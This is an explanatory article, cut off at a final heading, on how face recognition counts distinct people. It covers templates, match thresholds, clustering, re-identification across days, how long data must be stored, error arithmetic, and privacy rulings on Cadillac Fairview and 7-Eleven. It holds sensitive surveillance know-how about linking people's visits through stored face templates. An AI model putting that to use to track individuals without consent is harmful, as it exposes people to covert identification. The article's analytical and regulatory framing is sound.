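# Counting distinct people with face recognition: how it enables surveillance and how it is regulated

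## What it means to count distinct people by face

Counting distinct people means establishing how many different individuals appear before a camera or in a collection of photographs, counting each person only once. Software can do this by converting each face it finds into a list of numbers, comparing that list with those it already holds, and adding one to the total only when none is close enough. This doesn't require anyone's name, but it is still a form of face recognition, because the software must recognise a returning face to avoid counting it again.

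In the summer of 2018, the property company Cadillac Fairview ran small cameras behind the glass of the electronic map directories in 12 of its Canadian shopping malls. The company told regulators it wanted to monitor foot traffic patterns and estimate visitors' ages and genders. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) found that a contractor had stored one numerical representation for each sighting of a face, 5,061,324 in total, "from an unknown number of individuals".

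A mall manager who wants to know how many different people came this month has the same problem. A picture of the food court at noon shows only who is there at noon. A door sensor logs every entry, so a shop assistant returning from lunch adds one to the monthly total, just as a first-time visitor does.

### Heads, passages and people

A head count is the number of people visible in one image. A passage count is the number of times anyone crosses a line or passes a camera. A distinct count is the number of different people seen over some period. Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, visit a shop in one day, and Ana returns twice. A camera at the door takes one picture each time someone walks in.

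| Time | Who walks in | Head count in the picture | Passage count so far | Distinct count so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Ana and Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 13:00 | Ana | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 16:00 | Ana and Chloe | 2 | 5 | 3 |

No picture shows three people. Adding up the heads in all the pictures gives five, but only if the camera takes one picture per visit. At 25 frames a second, with each person in view for four seconds per visit, the same day adds up to 500 heads. Five is the correct count of passages, and it would help someone planning the width of the door, but it could equally come from five people who each came once or from one person who came five times.

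*DR.VIC* (Han, Bai and colleagues, 2022) draws the same contrast with two frames of a street scene that show 4 different people. Adding up the heads in each frame gives 6, because people who appear in both frames count twice. Counting the people who cross a virtual line on the pavement gives 1, because this misses everyone who stands still or walks another way.

One quick way to tell which count a supplier is offering is to check whether the number can go down. *SVCBench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models count in video, illustrates the difference with chairs. The number of chairs visible now rises and falls as the camera moves, while the number of different chairs seen so far can only stay level or rise. To count different chairs, a model must judge whether each chair that comes into view is new or a repeat.

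Counting passages also requires some tracking of individuals. *GateTrace* (2026), a study that grew out of counting pedestrians at the tunnel entrances of a football stadium, describes the usual arrangement, in which a tracker gives each person a number, tries to keep that number attached from frame to frame, and reports a crossing when the person's path passes a virtual line. The software can drop the number once the person has gone through the gate. To count distinct people, it has to keep some information about each person after they leave, so that it doesn't count them again if they return.

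### From a face to a template

The first step is face detection. Software searches the image for anything that looks like a face and draws a box round it. Detection does not compare faces, so a system that stops here can only produce a head count.

Next the software cuts out the box and feeds it to a neural network, a program whose internal settings come from training on examples. Out comes the template, a list of numbers that stands for the face (other names for it are faceprint, embedding and numerical representation). A well-documented early case is the Google system that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, described. Its template has 128 numbers. No engineer chose what each number should mean. During training the network received faces in threes: two pictures of one person and one of somebody else. Training adjusted the network towards a simple condition:

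distance between the two pictures of the same person + 0.2 < distance to the picture of the other person

The 0.2 is a safety margin. The researchers trained the network on 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people, then tested it on different people. The network can therefore produce a usable template of a shopper's face even if the shopper has never enrolled or appeared in any earlier database.

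To compare two faces, the software compares their templates. FaceNet subtracts one list from the other number by number, squares the differences and adds them up:

d(x, y) = (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₂₈ − y₁₂₈)²

The result ranges from 0, for identical templates, to 4, for templates that differ as much as possible. Many systems instead report a similarity score, which works the same way except that a higher number means the templates are more alike.

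Two photographs of one person almost never give identical templates, because light, angle and expression change. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system treats two templates as the same person. Schroff and colleagues, who used the distance between templates as the score, noted that a threshold of 1.1 would correctly classify every example pair printed in their paper. On a standard collection of test photographs, the best threshold was 1.242 for nearly every part of the data. Two faces at a distance of 1.2 would count as two people under the lower threshold but one under the higher. Over a month of visitors, such differences add up. A lax threshold merges strangers (a false match) and lowers the count, while a strict one splits a single visitor into several (a false non-match) and raises it. Testing is needed to find out how large these errors are in practice,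 but the count always depends on the chosen threshold.

### Verifying, identifying and grouping

Face recognition covers several tasks that are more alike than they sound. Verification tests whether two pictures show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face before unlocking, and takes one comparison. Identification means working out who a person is by comparing a new template with a stored set from known people and looking for the nearest. Clustering sorts unlabelled faces into groups, one for each supposed person.

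Schroff and colleagues presented FaceNet as a unified embedding "for face recognition and clustering", with the same template used for all of these tasks. Once the templates exist, they wrote, verification applies a threshold to the distance between two of them, identification searches for nearest neighbours, and clustering needs only standard techniques.

To count distinct people, software clusters the faces and counts the groups. If it sorts a photo archive into 300 groups, it reports 300 people. A live camera system can't wait until every face has been collected, so it usually adds each new face to an existing group or starts a new one as it goes. This closely resembles identification, because the system searches a stored set for the nearest template and checks whether it is near enough, but the templates are labeled with serial numbers instead of names. If an operator later learns who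 visitor 20,417 is, every sighting filed under that number is linked to that person, without any change to the template.

The Canadian malls show how easily recognizing faces gets confused with naming people. Cadillac Fairview called its technology "Anonymous Video Analytics" and maintained that it had no facial recognition capabilities. But an expert report the company commissioned referred to FaceNet, a face recognition model, and the investigators confirmed that the mall directories used it. The software was therefore recognition software, although the investigators found no evidence that anyone had used the templates to identify a shopper.

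### Who wants a distinct count

Retailers are the obvious customers for counts of distinct people. A shopping centre can measure how busy it is by counting entries, but it needs the number of different visitors to tell whether its business comes from a wide public or from regulars. Han and colleagues' reasons for counting pedestrians include transport management, the design of public space, evacuation planning and public safety. They name event attendance as a particular use for counting each person once.

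Transport planners often need to link two sightings of the same person. Suppose ten people board a bus at each of the first two stops and ten get off at each of the next two. Door counters can record these numbers correctly, but they can't show which passengers got off at which stop. Planners want an origin-destination matrix, a table of the number of journeys from each stop to each other stop. Kyatha and Taneja (2025), in *Recovering Origin-Destination Flows from Bus CCTV*, built such tables for buses in Nairobi and Kigali using the security cameras already on board, because most agencies in the region rely on costly manual surveys that give only a partial picture. Their software matches passengers at one door with passengers at the other by whole-body appearance, not by face. This is person re-identification, which means recognising that the same person appears on two cameras without necessarily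 knowing who they are. Matching that relies on clothing tends to become less useful when people change clothes, but this hardly matters during a bus journey.

Crowd safety is a weaker reason to count distinct people than it first appears. The Maha Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage festival, drew enormous crowds to the Indian city of Prayagraj over 45 days in early 2025. In Gulf News' *India uses AI to stop stampedes at Kumbh Mela* (2025), a senior police officer there told reporters that AI was helping organisers to avoid "critical mass in sensitive places". The danger in a crush comes from how many people are in one spot at one moment, so organisers need a head count, and it doesn't matter whether the same pilgrims stood there the day before.

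Officials put attendance at 660 million. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News pointed out that if this meant distinct people, it would be almost half of India's population. The figure is much more plausible as a number of visits. NewsX, an Indian news channel, reported that the organisers would measure the average time a pilgrim spent at the bathing steps to prevent double counting. According to Asianet Newsable, they planned to get that average from cameras that search for people by their attributes, radio-tagged wristbands, and a phone app for those who agreed to use it. If 1,000 people are present on average through a ten-hour day and each stays two hours, there were about 5,000 stays. This estimate doesn't require recognising every visitor. The method avoids counting people again when they linger, but it still counts a pilgrim who returns the next morning as a new stay.

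Face recognition can also be used on a smaller scale, to identify people who answer a survey repeatedly. From June 2020 to August 2021, the convenience chain 7-Eleven had tablets in 700 Australian stores on which customers could rate their visit, and it wanted to discard answers from anyone who filled in the form repeatedly. The Australian privacy commissioner's decision on the case, *Commissioner initiated investigation into 7-Eleven Stores Pty Ltd (Privacy)* (Falk, 2021), describes the system. The tablet photographed the customer at the start and end of the survey, a contractor's software made a template of the face, and a second program compared that template with every other from the same tablet over the previous 20 hours. Answers were flagged if there was a close match. By March 2021, customers had completed about 1.6 million surveys.

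Most people have probably encountered the technique in photo libraries. Schroff and colleagues showed that FaceNet could group pictures of one person from a user's collection, despite changes in lighting, pose and even age. Users usually want the groups themselves, and the number of people is a by-product.

### What the system has to remember

In all these uses, a system must store information about the people it has already counted to avoid counting them twice. What it must store depends mostly on how long the count runs and how many places it covers.

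For a short video the memory can be tiny. Han and colleagues count the people in the opening frame and then add only the newcomers in each later sample, which they find by comparing it with the sample before:

total = people in the first frame + newcomers in each later sample

Researchers still set the problem up this way, as in *Crowded Video Individual Counting Informed by Social Grouping and Spatial-Temporal Displacement Priors* (2026). The shortcut counts anyone who leaves and comes back as a new person. Han and colleagues accept this because people seldom return within a clip: in one set of crowd videos with 5,230 pedestrians, only 17 left the view and re-entered after an interval of 75 frames. The assumption fails in a shopping centre over a month, because regular visitors come back.

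A system that keeps templates for longer can recognize more returning people. The method in *Weakly Supervised Video Individual Counting* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) stores templates of recently seen pedestrians and deletes each one when a countdown ends, restarting the countdown if the person reappears. 7-Eleven compared faces only with those captured on the same tablet in the previous 20 hours, so it could not detect a customer who answered its survey at two branches, or again more than 20 hours later.

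Adding up daily counts of distinct people does not give the monthly count. If Ana visits on Monday and Tuesday, each day's count includes her, so the sum counts her twice. To count her once, the system has to keep something overnight that links her two visits. For a monthly count across several entrances, it has to be able to link every visitor's visits across all the entrances for the whole month.

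Operators can keep far more face data than a count needs. 7-Eleven needed 20 hours of templates but had set no period for deleting them. The Canadian directories needed a template only while a shopper stood in view, to tell one face from another. A person who left and returned got a new random number, so the system was not attempting to count distinct people. Yet it sent the templates to a server, each with a time, a place and an estimate of age and gender. The contractor could not tell investigators why, because the programmer responsible had left. At the 128 bytes per face that Schroff and colleagues give for FaceNet, all five million templates would fit in about 650 megabytes, so storage cost gives an operator no reason to delete them.

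Anyone assessing such a system can ask these questions in roughly this order. How does it recognize a person it has already counted, and how inaccurate can the total be? Are the stored data anonymous, and what else could their holder do with them? What do the people in front of the camera stand to gain or lose? Does data protection law treat the count as biometric identification, and do further rules apply because the camera covers a public place or the photographs came from the web? Was a distinct count necessary, or would it have been enough to count passages or heads, or to keep the data for less time?

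## How a system decides whether it has seen a person before

The clues a system can use to recognise people depend on how much time passes between sightings. Over three seconds, it can use where a person was standing, and over an afternoon, it can use their coat. After a week, it has to rely on their face, build or walk. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of counting methods, notes that researchers often evaluate different kinds of video counting with the same test and score, so readers may need to check which kind a quoted figure refers to.

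### One camera and one short clip

Video individual counting is the task of counting the distinct people in a single video. Han and colleagues introduced it in 2022, along with DRNet, a neural network for the task.

The obvious method, tracking everyone from frame to frame and counting the tracks, overcounts people in a crowd because heads keep disappearing behind other heads. When the tracker loses a person and detects them again a moment later, it assigns them a new identity. For one test scene with 734 pedestrians, a tracker's standard output contained 7,011 identities.

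DRNet takes one frame every three seconds and compares it only with the previous sample, rather than following people through the whole clip. As in the earlier formula, the total is the number of people in the first frame plus the newcomers in each later sample.

Suppose a camera over a square sees 40 people at the start, and people then come and go as follows.

| Time | Arrivals | Departures | Head count | Distinct count so far |
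|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | – | 40 | 40 |
| 3 s | 6 | 4 | 42 | 46 |
| 6 s | 9 | 6 | 45 | 55 |
| 9 s | 5 | 7 | 43 | 60 |

The distinct count is 40 + 6 + 9 + 5 = 60, the people present at the start plus the later arrivals. Adding the four head counts gives 170, because most people appear in several samples. The formula does not include departures. If three of the last five arrivals had been in the square at the start, left, and come back, the true count would be 57, but the formula would still give 60.

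Counting the newcomers is the hard part. DRNet marks the centre of every head in both frames and computes a list of 256 numbers from the patch of image around each one. This list works like a face template, but DRNet can compute it even when people have their backs to the camera. To compare two heads, the network multiplies their lists number by number and adds up the products. A high total means the heads look alike.

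If DRNet matched each head in the later frame to its closest match separately, it could match two heads to the same person. It therefore works out all the pairings together using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost. Every person in the earlier frame has one unit to send, and every person in the later frame must receive one. Sending a unit between two heads that look alike has a low cost. Han and colleagues gave the table of pairings an extra row, which supplies units to people who have just arrived, and an extra column, which takes the units of people who have left. Here is an invented solution with Ana and Ben in the earlier frame and three heads in the later one.

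| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ben | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Newcomer | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | – |

The column under each head adds up to 1. Head 1 is very probably Ana and head 2 is probably Ben, while head 3 resembles neither. The newcomer row sums to 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.3 newcomers. The correct count is 1, and most of the excess comes from uncertainty about whether head 2 is Ben. Because the network adds up these shares instead of deciding yes or no for each head, its totals are fractional, such as 752.8 people for one test scene.

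A standard procedure finds the table by rescaling the rows and columns in turn, 100 times, until they have the right sums. During training, DRNet also learns the threshold for how poor a match must be before a head goes to the newcomer row. Han and colleagues also tried the Hungarian algorithm, an older method for strict one-to-one pairing, but someone has to set its threshold by hand, and the network can't learn gradually from its yes-or-no answers.

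DRNet counts returning people again, but this matters very little in the crowd videos mentioned earlier, where only about one pedestrian in 300 left and came back. Few people had time to do so, because the nine clips in that set, called CroHD, last 498 seconds in total, less than a minute each on average. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle someone who comes back after about a minute. It also misses people who enter and leave within a second, and the researchers had no hour-long videos to test it on.

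### Counting newcomers without knowing who is who

Later methods rely on the fact that a count can be right even when the software matches the wrong people between frames. If two friends cross a square together and the software mistakes each for the other, it still counts two people who were there before and no newcomers. Liu and colleagues had already used this principle in their 2023 counter, CGNet, and later used it to reduce the work of labelling training videos. Their annotators marked only who had just arrived and who was about to leave, instead of linking each person from frame to frame. For a pair of frames with 645 and 724 people, this took under ten minutes instead of almost 28.

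*Video Individual Counting with Implicit One-to-Many Matching* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by matching people to groups. Pedestrians tend to walk in groups, and even strangers walking side by side move at a similar speed in a similar direction. The network may therefore match a person to anyone in the group that was around them three seconds earlier, and during training a match with a near neighbour counts as correct. If a passing umbrella hides one member of a family, the network can use the others for the match instead. The software then subtracts the number of matches from the number of people in the later frame to get the number of newcomers. This method reduced errors on both standard sets of test videos.

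*Crowded Video Individual Counting Informed by Social Grouping and Spatial-Temporal Displacement Priors*, the same group's 2026 version, also accounts for how far people can move between frames. Many heads in a dense crowd look alike, but only a few are near enough to be the same person two or three seconds later. The network computes the distance between the two positions in every possible pairing and gives less weight to pairs that are far apart. It learns how large this penalty should be, and the penalty rises faster for sideways movement across the picture than for movement up or down it.

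To test this, the researchers collected 80 surveillance videos from 15 Wuhan metro stations, most of them two to eight minutes long. Errors build up over videos of this length because each sample adds its own mistakes to the total. Annotators marked a passenger as an arrival if they did not appear in the previous sample, two seconds earlier. A passenger who walks out of view and returns after a minute is therefore labeled as an arrival twice, so a system could score perfectly and still count that passenger as two people.

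The method also suits a moving camera. *Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (2026) applies the same sum to drone footage, where people come into view because the drone flies towards them. Its network estimates a map of where the newcomers are in each frame, then adds up the map's values to count them.

All these systems can discard their data on a person within seconds. CGNet keeps it slightly longer so that it can recognize people who briefly step out of view. It deletes a template after three samples in a row without a match, or about nine seconds at one sample every three seconds. When Liu and colleagues doubled the limit to six samples, the count got worse. Few of the people who had left were going to return, so most of the extra templates could only cause false matches. In the most crowded scenes, even keeping templates for three samples made the count worse.

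An operator counting people in short clips has no technical reason to keep templates for more than a few seconds. Longer storage is useful only for recognising people who return later, which requires much better templates.

### Several cameras, or several days

Suppose Ana enters a shopping centre by the north door on Monday, and by the south door on Thursday in a different coat. The system has to recognise her by her appearance alone, because where she was on Monday and who was walking beside her don't help. Since it can't predict on Monday which visitors will return, it has to keep everyone's template, including those of people who never do.

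Deciding whether a system has seen a person before is called person re-identification. The buses in Nairobi and Kigali do the same thing over a shorter time. The system computes a template from a new picture, called the query, and ranks the stored pictures, called the gallery, by their similarity to it. If the top result is similar enough, the system treats the two pictures as showing the same person.

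Most methods assume that people keep the same clothes on, as Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026) note in *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*. Clothing helps a system match people whose faces are too small or turned away. Over weeks, though, the system can mistake a regular visitor in a new jacket for a stranger, or count two strangers in the same football shirt as one person. Methods designed to handle changes of clothing use the structure of the face, the shape of the body, or gait (the way a person walks). A system that uses cues other than the face can therefore still recognise someone who covers their face.

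Recent systems score high on some tests. Researchers usually report rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the top result is the right person. The system in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026), which is trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it compares, reached 87.7% on CUHK03 and 86.8% on MSMT17, two standard datasets, and 90.2% on VC-Clothes, where people change clothes.

Such results do not carry over well to other places. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues cite two leading systems designed to recognise people who have changed clothes. SapiensID recognises faces and bodies with a single network, and DIFFER learns to separate identity from clothing. On a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards ranking all the pictures of the right person near the top, SapiensID scores 72.6 on one collection and 17.8 on another. DIFFER does worse on the first, at 64.7, and better on the second,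 at 31.6. The researchers think the two systems rely on different cues and therefore make different mistakes.

The researchers tested both systems on CHIRLA, a set of recordings that neither was trained on. Seven cameras filmed 22 people in an office over seven months, and the participants changed clothes between sessions. When both systems ranked the same person first, that result was correct about three times in four. Their top results differed in about 60% of the searches. For those, the researchers pooled the top eight pictures from each system and had Qwen3.6-27B rank them. Qwen3.6-27B is a general-purpose AI model that takes both images and text, and it was not trained for this task. The table gives rank-1 accuracy for the better specialist system, SapiensID, and for the combined system.

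| Situation | SapiensID alone | With the general model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, person reappears | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Same session, several cameras | 61.3% | 76.1% |
| Different days | 35.5% | 46.9% |
| Different days, several cameras | 43.4% | 57.0% |
| Average | 51.4% | 64.4% |

The judge helped in every situation, but across different days the combined system still ranked the wrong person first about half the time, with only 22 people to choose from. A shopping centre has thousands of visitors, though its cameras may get a clearer view of faces at a well-lit door than office cameras do. CHIRLA is therefore useful for judging how much harder recognition gets when days pass and people change clothes, but not for estimating the accuracy of a particular installation.

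The test is also easier than counting because Dominguez-Dager and colleagues used a closed set, in which everyone the system searches for is somewhere in the gallery. The system only has to pick the most similar picture. A counter can't assume that everyone is in the gallery, because many of the people at the door are there for the first time. It has to decide whether the best match is close enough to count as the same person, and add one to the total if it isn't. A rank-1 score doesn't measure how well a system makes this decision.

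An operator who adds a general model as a judge to get better accuracy would also have to keep photographs of past visitors, because the general model works from the pictures themselves. The specialist systems can search a gallery of templates, which are lists of numbers. *Multimodal LLM-Empowered Re-Ranking for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* (2026) takes a similar approach but gives the general model special training for the task, so this combination may well become common in commercial systems.

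### Photo and video archives

Counting the people in an archive has one advantage over counting at a door, which is that all the pictures are available at once. The usual technique is clustering. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Find every face and compute its template.
2. For each template, look up its nearest neighbours, the few other templates most like it.
3. Link two neighbours if their similarity is above the threshold.
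4. Treat every set of faces joined by links as one person, and count the sets.

The second step saves a lot of computation. An archive with 10,000 faces contains almost 50 million pairs, and nearly all of them show people who look nothing alike. Fast methods for finding neighbours make it practical to search much larger collections, such as the database of photos scraped from the web that the company Clearview AI offers to the police.

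An example with five photographs shows how the links turn into a count. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, photos A and B score 0.82, B and C score 0.64, A and C score 0.48, C and D score 0.55, and D and E score 0.71. All other pairs score below 0.4.

| Threshold | Links | Groups | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | A–B, D–E | {A, B}, {C}, {D, E} | 3 |
| 0.60 | A–B, B–C, D–E | {A, B, C}, {D, E} | 2 |
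| 0.50 | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | {A, B, C, D, E} | 1 |

The same five photographs can be counted as one, two or three people, depending on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.60, photos A and C end up in the same group although their similarity is only 0.48, because B connects them. This is often what the user wants, since A might show a face from the front, C the same face in profile, and B something in between. But one blurred picture that resembles two different people can join all their photographs into a single group, so that the system counts two people as one. Larger archives create more opportunities for such chains.

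Researchers have several ways to limit the effect of these errors. Some methods link each face only to its closest neighbour. In video, software can assume that two faces in the same frame belong to different people, unless a mirror or poster is in view. Other methods use more complex networks to group the templates, as in *Enhancing Noise Resilience in Face Clustering via Sparse Differential Transformer* (2025), which aims to make clustering less sensitive to noise.

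Photo apps can group the faces in a user's library in this way without knowing any names. The user can label a group "Grandma" or leave it unnamed. To sort new pictures into the same groups, the app has to keep templates or some summary of each group. It therefore holds face data on everyone in the library, including friends and passers-by who never installed the app, and this practice has led to lawsuits.

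Adding pictures to an archive can also lower the software's count of distinct people, even though the true number can't fall. If an app has filed front views and profiles of one person as two people, a photograph taken from an angle in between may lead it to merge the two groups.

### Grouping faces as they arrive

Online clustering means sorting each face into a group as it appears, as a live camera must. Liao, Garde-Hansen and colleagues (2026) present a recent online clustering system for long videos in *VISTA*. They tested it on 15 episodes of three television series, where lighting, angle and costume vary widely and the correct answer is known.

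VISTA uses FaceNet, the model from the Canadian mall directories. It collects pictures of a face from up to 24 frames of continuous footage, which gives a steadier template than a single frame, and compares the result with every group of faces it has formed so far. If the similarity is high, the face joins the group. If it is low, the system normally rules the group out, and a face that fits no group starts a new one. If the similarity is in between, other networks estimate the person's gender, age, clothing and hair, and VISTA raises or lowers the score depending on whether these match the group's. After a long gap it ignores clothing and hair, because characters change costume.

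VISTA adjusts its thresholds as the video runs. It looks for two clusters among the last 150 similarity scores, a lower one from comparisons of different people and a higher one from comparisons of the same person, and moves its thresholds to fit them. In a dark scene, all the scores shift, so a fixed threshold would start counting two people as one or one person as two.

Liao and colleagues report purity, which measures how far each group consists of one person's faces. VISTA reached 97% on the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, 87% on the darker *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* and 80% on *Sherlock*, which has many disguises. An earlier online method using the same face templates reached 92%, 65% and 76% on the same shows.

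Purity is a poor guide to how well a system counts people, because splitting one person's faces across several groups can raise it. If every face had its own group, purity would be perfect. One simpler online method in the same study scored 99.7% purity on *The Big Bang Theory* but produced 4.5 times as many groups as there were people. On *Sherlock* it scored 91% with almost 40 times as many groups as people. Such splitting is a minor problem when searching for a character's scenes, but it makes a count of distinct people far too high. A buyer who needs a count would learn more by asking the supplier for the number of groups compared with the true number of people, in footage from a similar place.

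Counting people is also easier in some respects on television than in a shopping centre, because an episode has a limited cast and the camera operator tries to show their faces. Liao and colleagues state that nobody has yet validated the method beyond scripted television. The full system processes seven or eight frames a second on one professional graphics card. More than 99% of that time goes to finding faces and computing templates and attributes, and very little to deciding whether a face is new.

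### Can general-purpose AI models do this?

Multimodal models, general-purpose AI systems that accept pictures as well as text, can compare two faces, and researchers already use them for this. *NarrativeTrack* (2026), a test of how well models follow the characters in a story, gives a model a reference picture and a batch of cropped faces to determine which of them show the same person. The model is instructed to use facial features, hair and accessories, and to consider clothing or background only when part of the face is hidden.

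Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, tested open multimodal models on six standard face datasets and found that specialised face recognition networks were better at close comparisons. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports equal error rates for several small open models. The equal error rate is the rate of mistakes at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally frequent. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was about 10% on a dataset with several pictures of each person, which let the model average its judgements, and about 35% on another with less material per person. At 35%, roughly one comparison in three is wrong, which is too many for a useful count.

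Keeping a running count is also difficult. In the video test SVCBench, Liu and colleagues asked models at several points in a video how many different people or objects had appeared so far. A perfect answer earned 100, and an answer more than 15% off earned almost nothing. People scored 94.5 and the best model scored 37.8. A model that received the questions without the video scored 15.8 by guessing.

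One experiment isolated the problem of recognizing something that returns to view. A camera turned on the spot in a room with a single bench, so the bench repeatedly left the view and came back, and the correct count was always one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 76 over the first ten turns, but its score had dropped to 28 by the sixtieth turn because it increasingly counted the returning bench as a new one. The human participants scored 100 throughout. A visitor who passes the same camera every day would pose the same problem.

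Those results date from March 2026, but newer models have similar trouble with still images. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, October 2026) tested 40 models on photographs with mirrors and glass. One photograph shows five cats, but only four exist, because one also appears in a mirror. Models were asked several questions about each scene, such as how many cats appear, how many there are, and how many are visible both directly and as a reflection. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model, answered all the questions about a scene correctly in 13.4% of cases, compared with 3.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 96% for people. Most models were much better at counting appearances than at working out which ones were of the same object. They did better when related questions were asked together, which suggests that part of the trouble is keeping the answers consistent.

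The researchers chose these scenes to be confusing, and mirrors are rare in front of a shop's door camera, but this weakness is the one that matters for a distinct count. General-purpose models can now usefully judge a short list of possible matches, as they did on CHIRLA, but something else has to produce the list. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues consider it infeasible for such a model to scan a large gallery by itself. A supplier who offers a distinct count from a general-purpose model should therefore be able to explain where the record of people already counted is kept, which in most cases will be in a database of templates.

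### What each question requires

The table lists the minimum a system must store to answer each question by tracking or by matching templates. The time limits for short clips come from the methods described above, and other systems may use slightly different limits.

| Question asked | What the system must store | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| How many people are in view now? | Nothing once it has the number | No time at all |
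| How many times did someone cross this line? | A track number and recent positions for each person in view | Until the person has crossed or left, usually seconds |
| How many different people appear in this clip, if returns count as new? | Head descriptions, and in some methods positions, from the previous sample | 2 to 3 seconds |
| How many different people appear in this clip, if someone may step out of view briefly? | Templates of recently seen people | About 9 seconds after the last sighting |
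| How many different people came today, through any entrance? | A template of every visitor's face or whole body, in a form that all the cameras can search | Until the end of the day |
| How many different people came this month? | A template of every visitor that still works after a change of clothes, usually of the face | The whole month |
| How many different people are in this fixed archive? | A template of every face in it | Until the clustering is finished |
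| How many different people are in this growing photo library? | Templates of all the faces, or a summary of each group | As long as the library keeps growing |

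## How far the count can be trusted

A system that stores every template it needs can still miscount. False matches lower the count, false non-matches raise it, and changing the threshold to reduce one error increases the other.

The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people visited a shop last month, and the software split 200 of them in two and merged 200 pairs of strangers. It would report the correct total of 1,000 visitors. But the shop's figures for regulars and for visits per person would be wrong, because they come from the same groups of faces. The total might also become wrong as pictures accumulate, since the two errors grow at different rates.

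### How small error rates add up

False links add up because an archive contains so many pairs of pictures: 10,000 face captures make 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000. Suppose the captures show 1,000 people ten times each, and the software never fails to link two pictures of the same person. If false links fall at random, the totals come out roughly like this:

| False match rate | False links | People counted (true number 1,000) |
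|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 950 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 |

In the last row, each person has ten false links on average, which is enough to chain almost everyone into one group. Real systems usually do better, because false links are concentrated among people who look alike and good clustering methods break up long chains. But doubling the number of pictures roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The Canadian malls collected about five million templates from an unknown number of people. Five million templates make about 12.5 trillion pairs, so a false match rate of one in a million would give about 12.5 million false links.

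Keeping that archive to 50 false links would require a false match rate of about one in 250 billion. Developers rarely discuss rates anywhere near that low. At a 2025 conference of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of face recognition, the American face recognition company ROC argued that testing at one in a million may no longer be strict enough. It suggested one in 10 million or one in 100 million.

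This arithmetic treats every comparison as independent, which is wrong for some products. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), some search algorithms keep their false alarm rate stable as the database grows. An operator with a large archive therefore needs error rates measured at that size, because figures from a small trial may not scale as expected.

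False non-matches grow in proportion to the number of pictures. If a camera captures the same 1,000 people ten times each, and 2% of captures fail to link to the person's other pictures, the software counts each of those 200 captures as a new person. It reports 1,200 people, an error of 20%. With 100 captures of each person, the same 2% failure rate would add 2,000 nonexistent people and triple the count.

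### Measured errors in crowd videos

Researchers have tested the accuracy of the count mainly on short videos. Two common test collections are SenseCrowd, with 634 videos, and CroHD, with five test scenes that are mostly more crowded. One of the two main scores, the mean absolute error, is the average number of people by which the count is off. The other, the weighted relative absolute error, is the average percentage by which it is off, with longer videos given more weight.

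Suppose software counts 110 people in a 60-second video of 100 people, and 35 in a 20-second video of 50. The mean absolute error is (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.5 people. The percentage errors are 10% and 30%, and their average weighted by video length is (60 × 10% + 20 × 30%) / 80 = 15%.

The table compares four generations of video counters with FairMOT, a conventional tracker. OMAN, the 2025 method from Zhu and colleagues, matches people to groups, and the 2026 version, OMAN++, also accounts for how far people can move.

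| Method | SenseCrowd, people off | SenseCrowd, % off | CroHD, people off | CroHD, % off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairMOT (tracker) | 35.4 | 48.9 | 256.2 | 34.1 |
| DRNet (2022) | 12.3 | 12.7 | 141.1 | 27.4 |
| CGNet (2023) | 8.9 | 12.6 | 75.0 | 14.5 |
| OMAN (2025) | 8.3 | 11.1 | 38.6 | 8.3 |
| OMAN++ (2026) | 7.7 | 10.4 | 35.4 | 7.9 |

An average error of 8 to 10% is good enough for many planning purposes, but errors can vary widely between scenes. *Crowded Video Individual Counting Informed by Social Grouping and Spatial-Temporal Displacement Priors* gives these totals for OMAN++ and HeadHunter-T, another tracker, on the five CroHD scenes.

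| Scene | True number | OMAN++ | HeadHunter-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 138 | 198 |
| 2 | 737 | 639 | 636 |
| 3 | 734 | 698 | 219 |
| 4 | 1,040 | 1,048 | 458 |
| 5 | 321 | 291 | 324 |

The HeadHunter-T software misses 70% of the people in the third scene, but a supplier who demonstrated it only on the fifth could advertise an error of 1%.

Crowding and camera position also affect accuracy. On SenseCrowd, OMAN++ is off by 3.3 people on average in the sparsest videos and by 47.9 in the densest. In the Wuhan metro, its error averages 19.8%, ranging from 11.5% at the fare gates to over 43% in lobbies and at exits and entrances. The researchers masked areas where people were too blurred or hidden to tell apart, so these figures leave out the hardest parts of the footage.

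The supplier's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. On SenseCrowd, OMAN++ had an error of 10.4% when it compared frames three seconds apart, 15.7% at five seconds and 18.6% at one second. The error at one second was probably higher because more comparisons give more chances for mistakes.

### What NIST's face recognition tests measure

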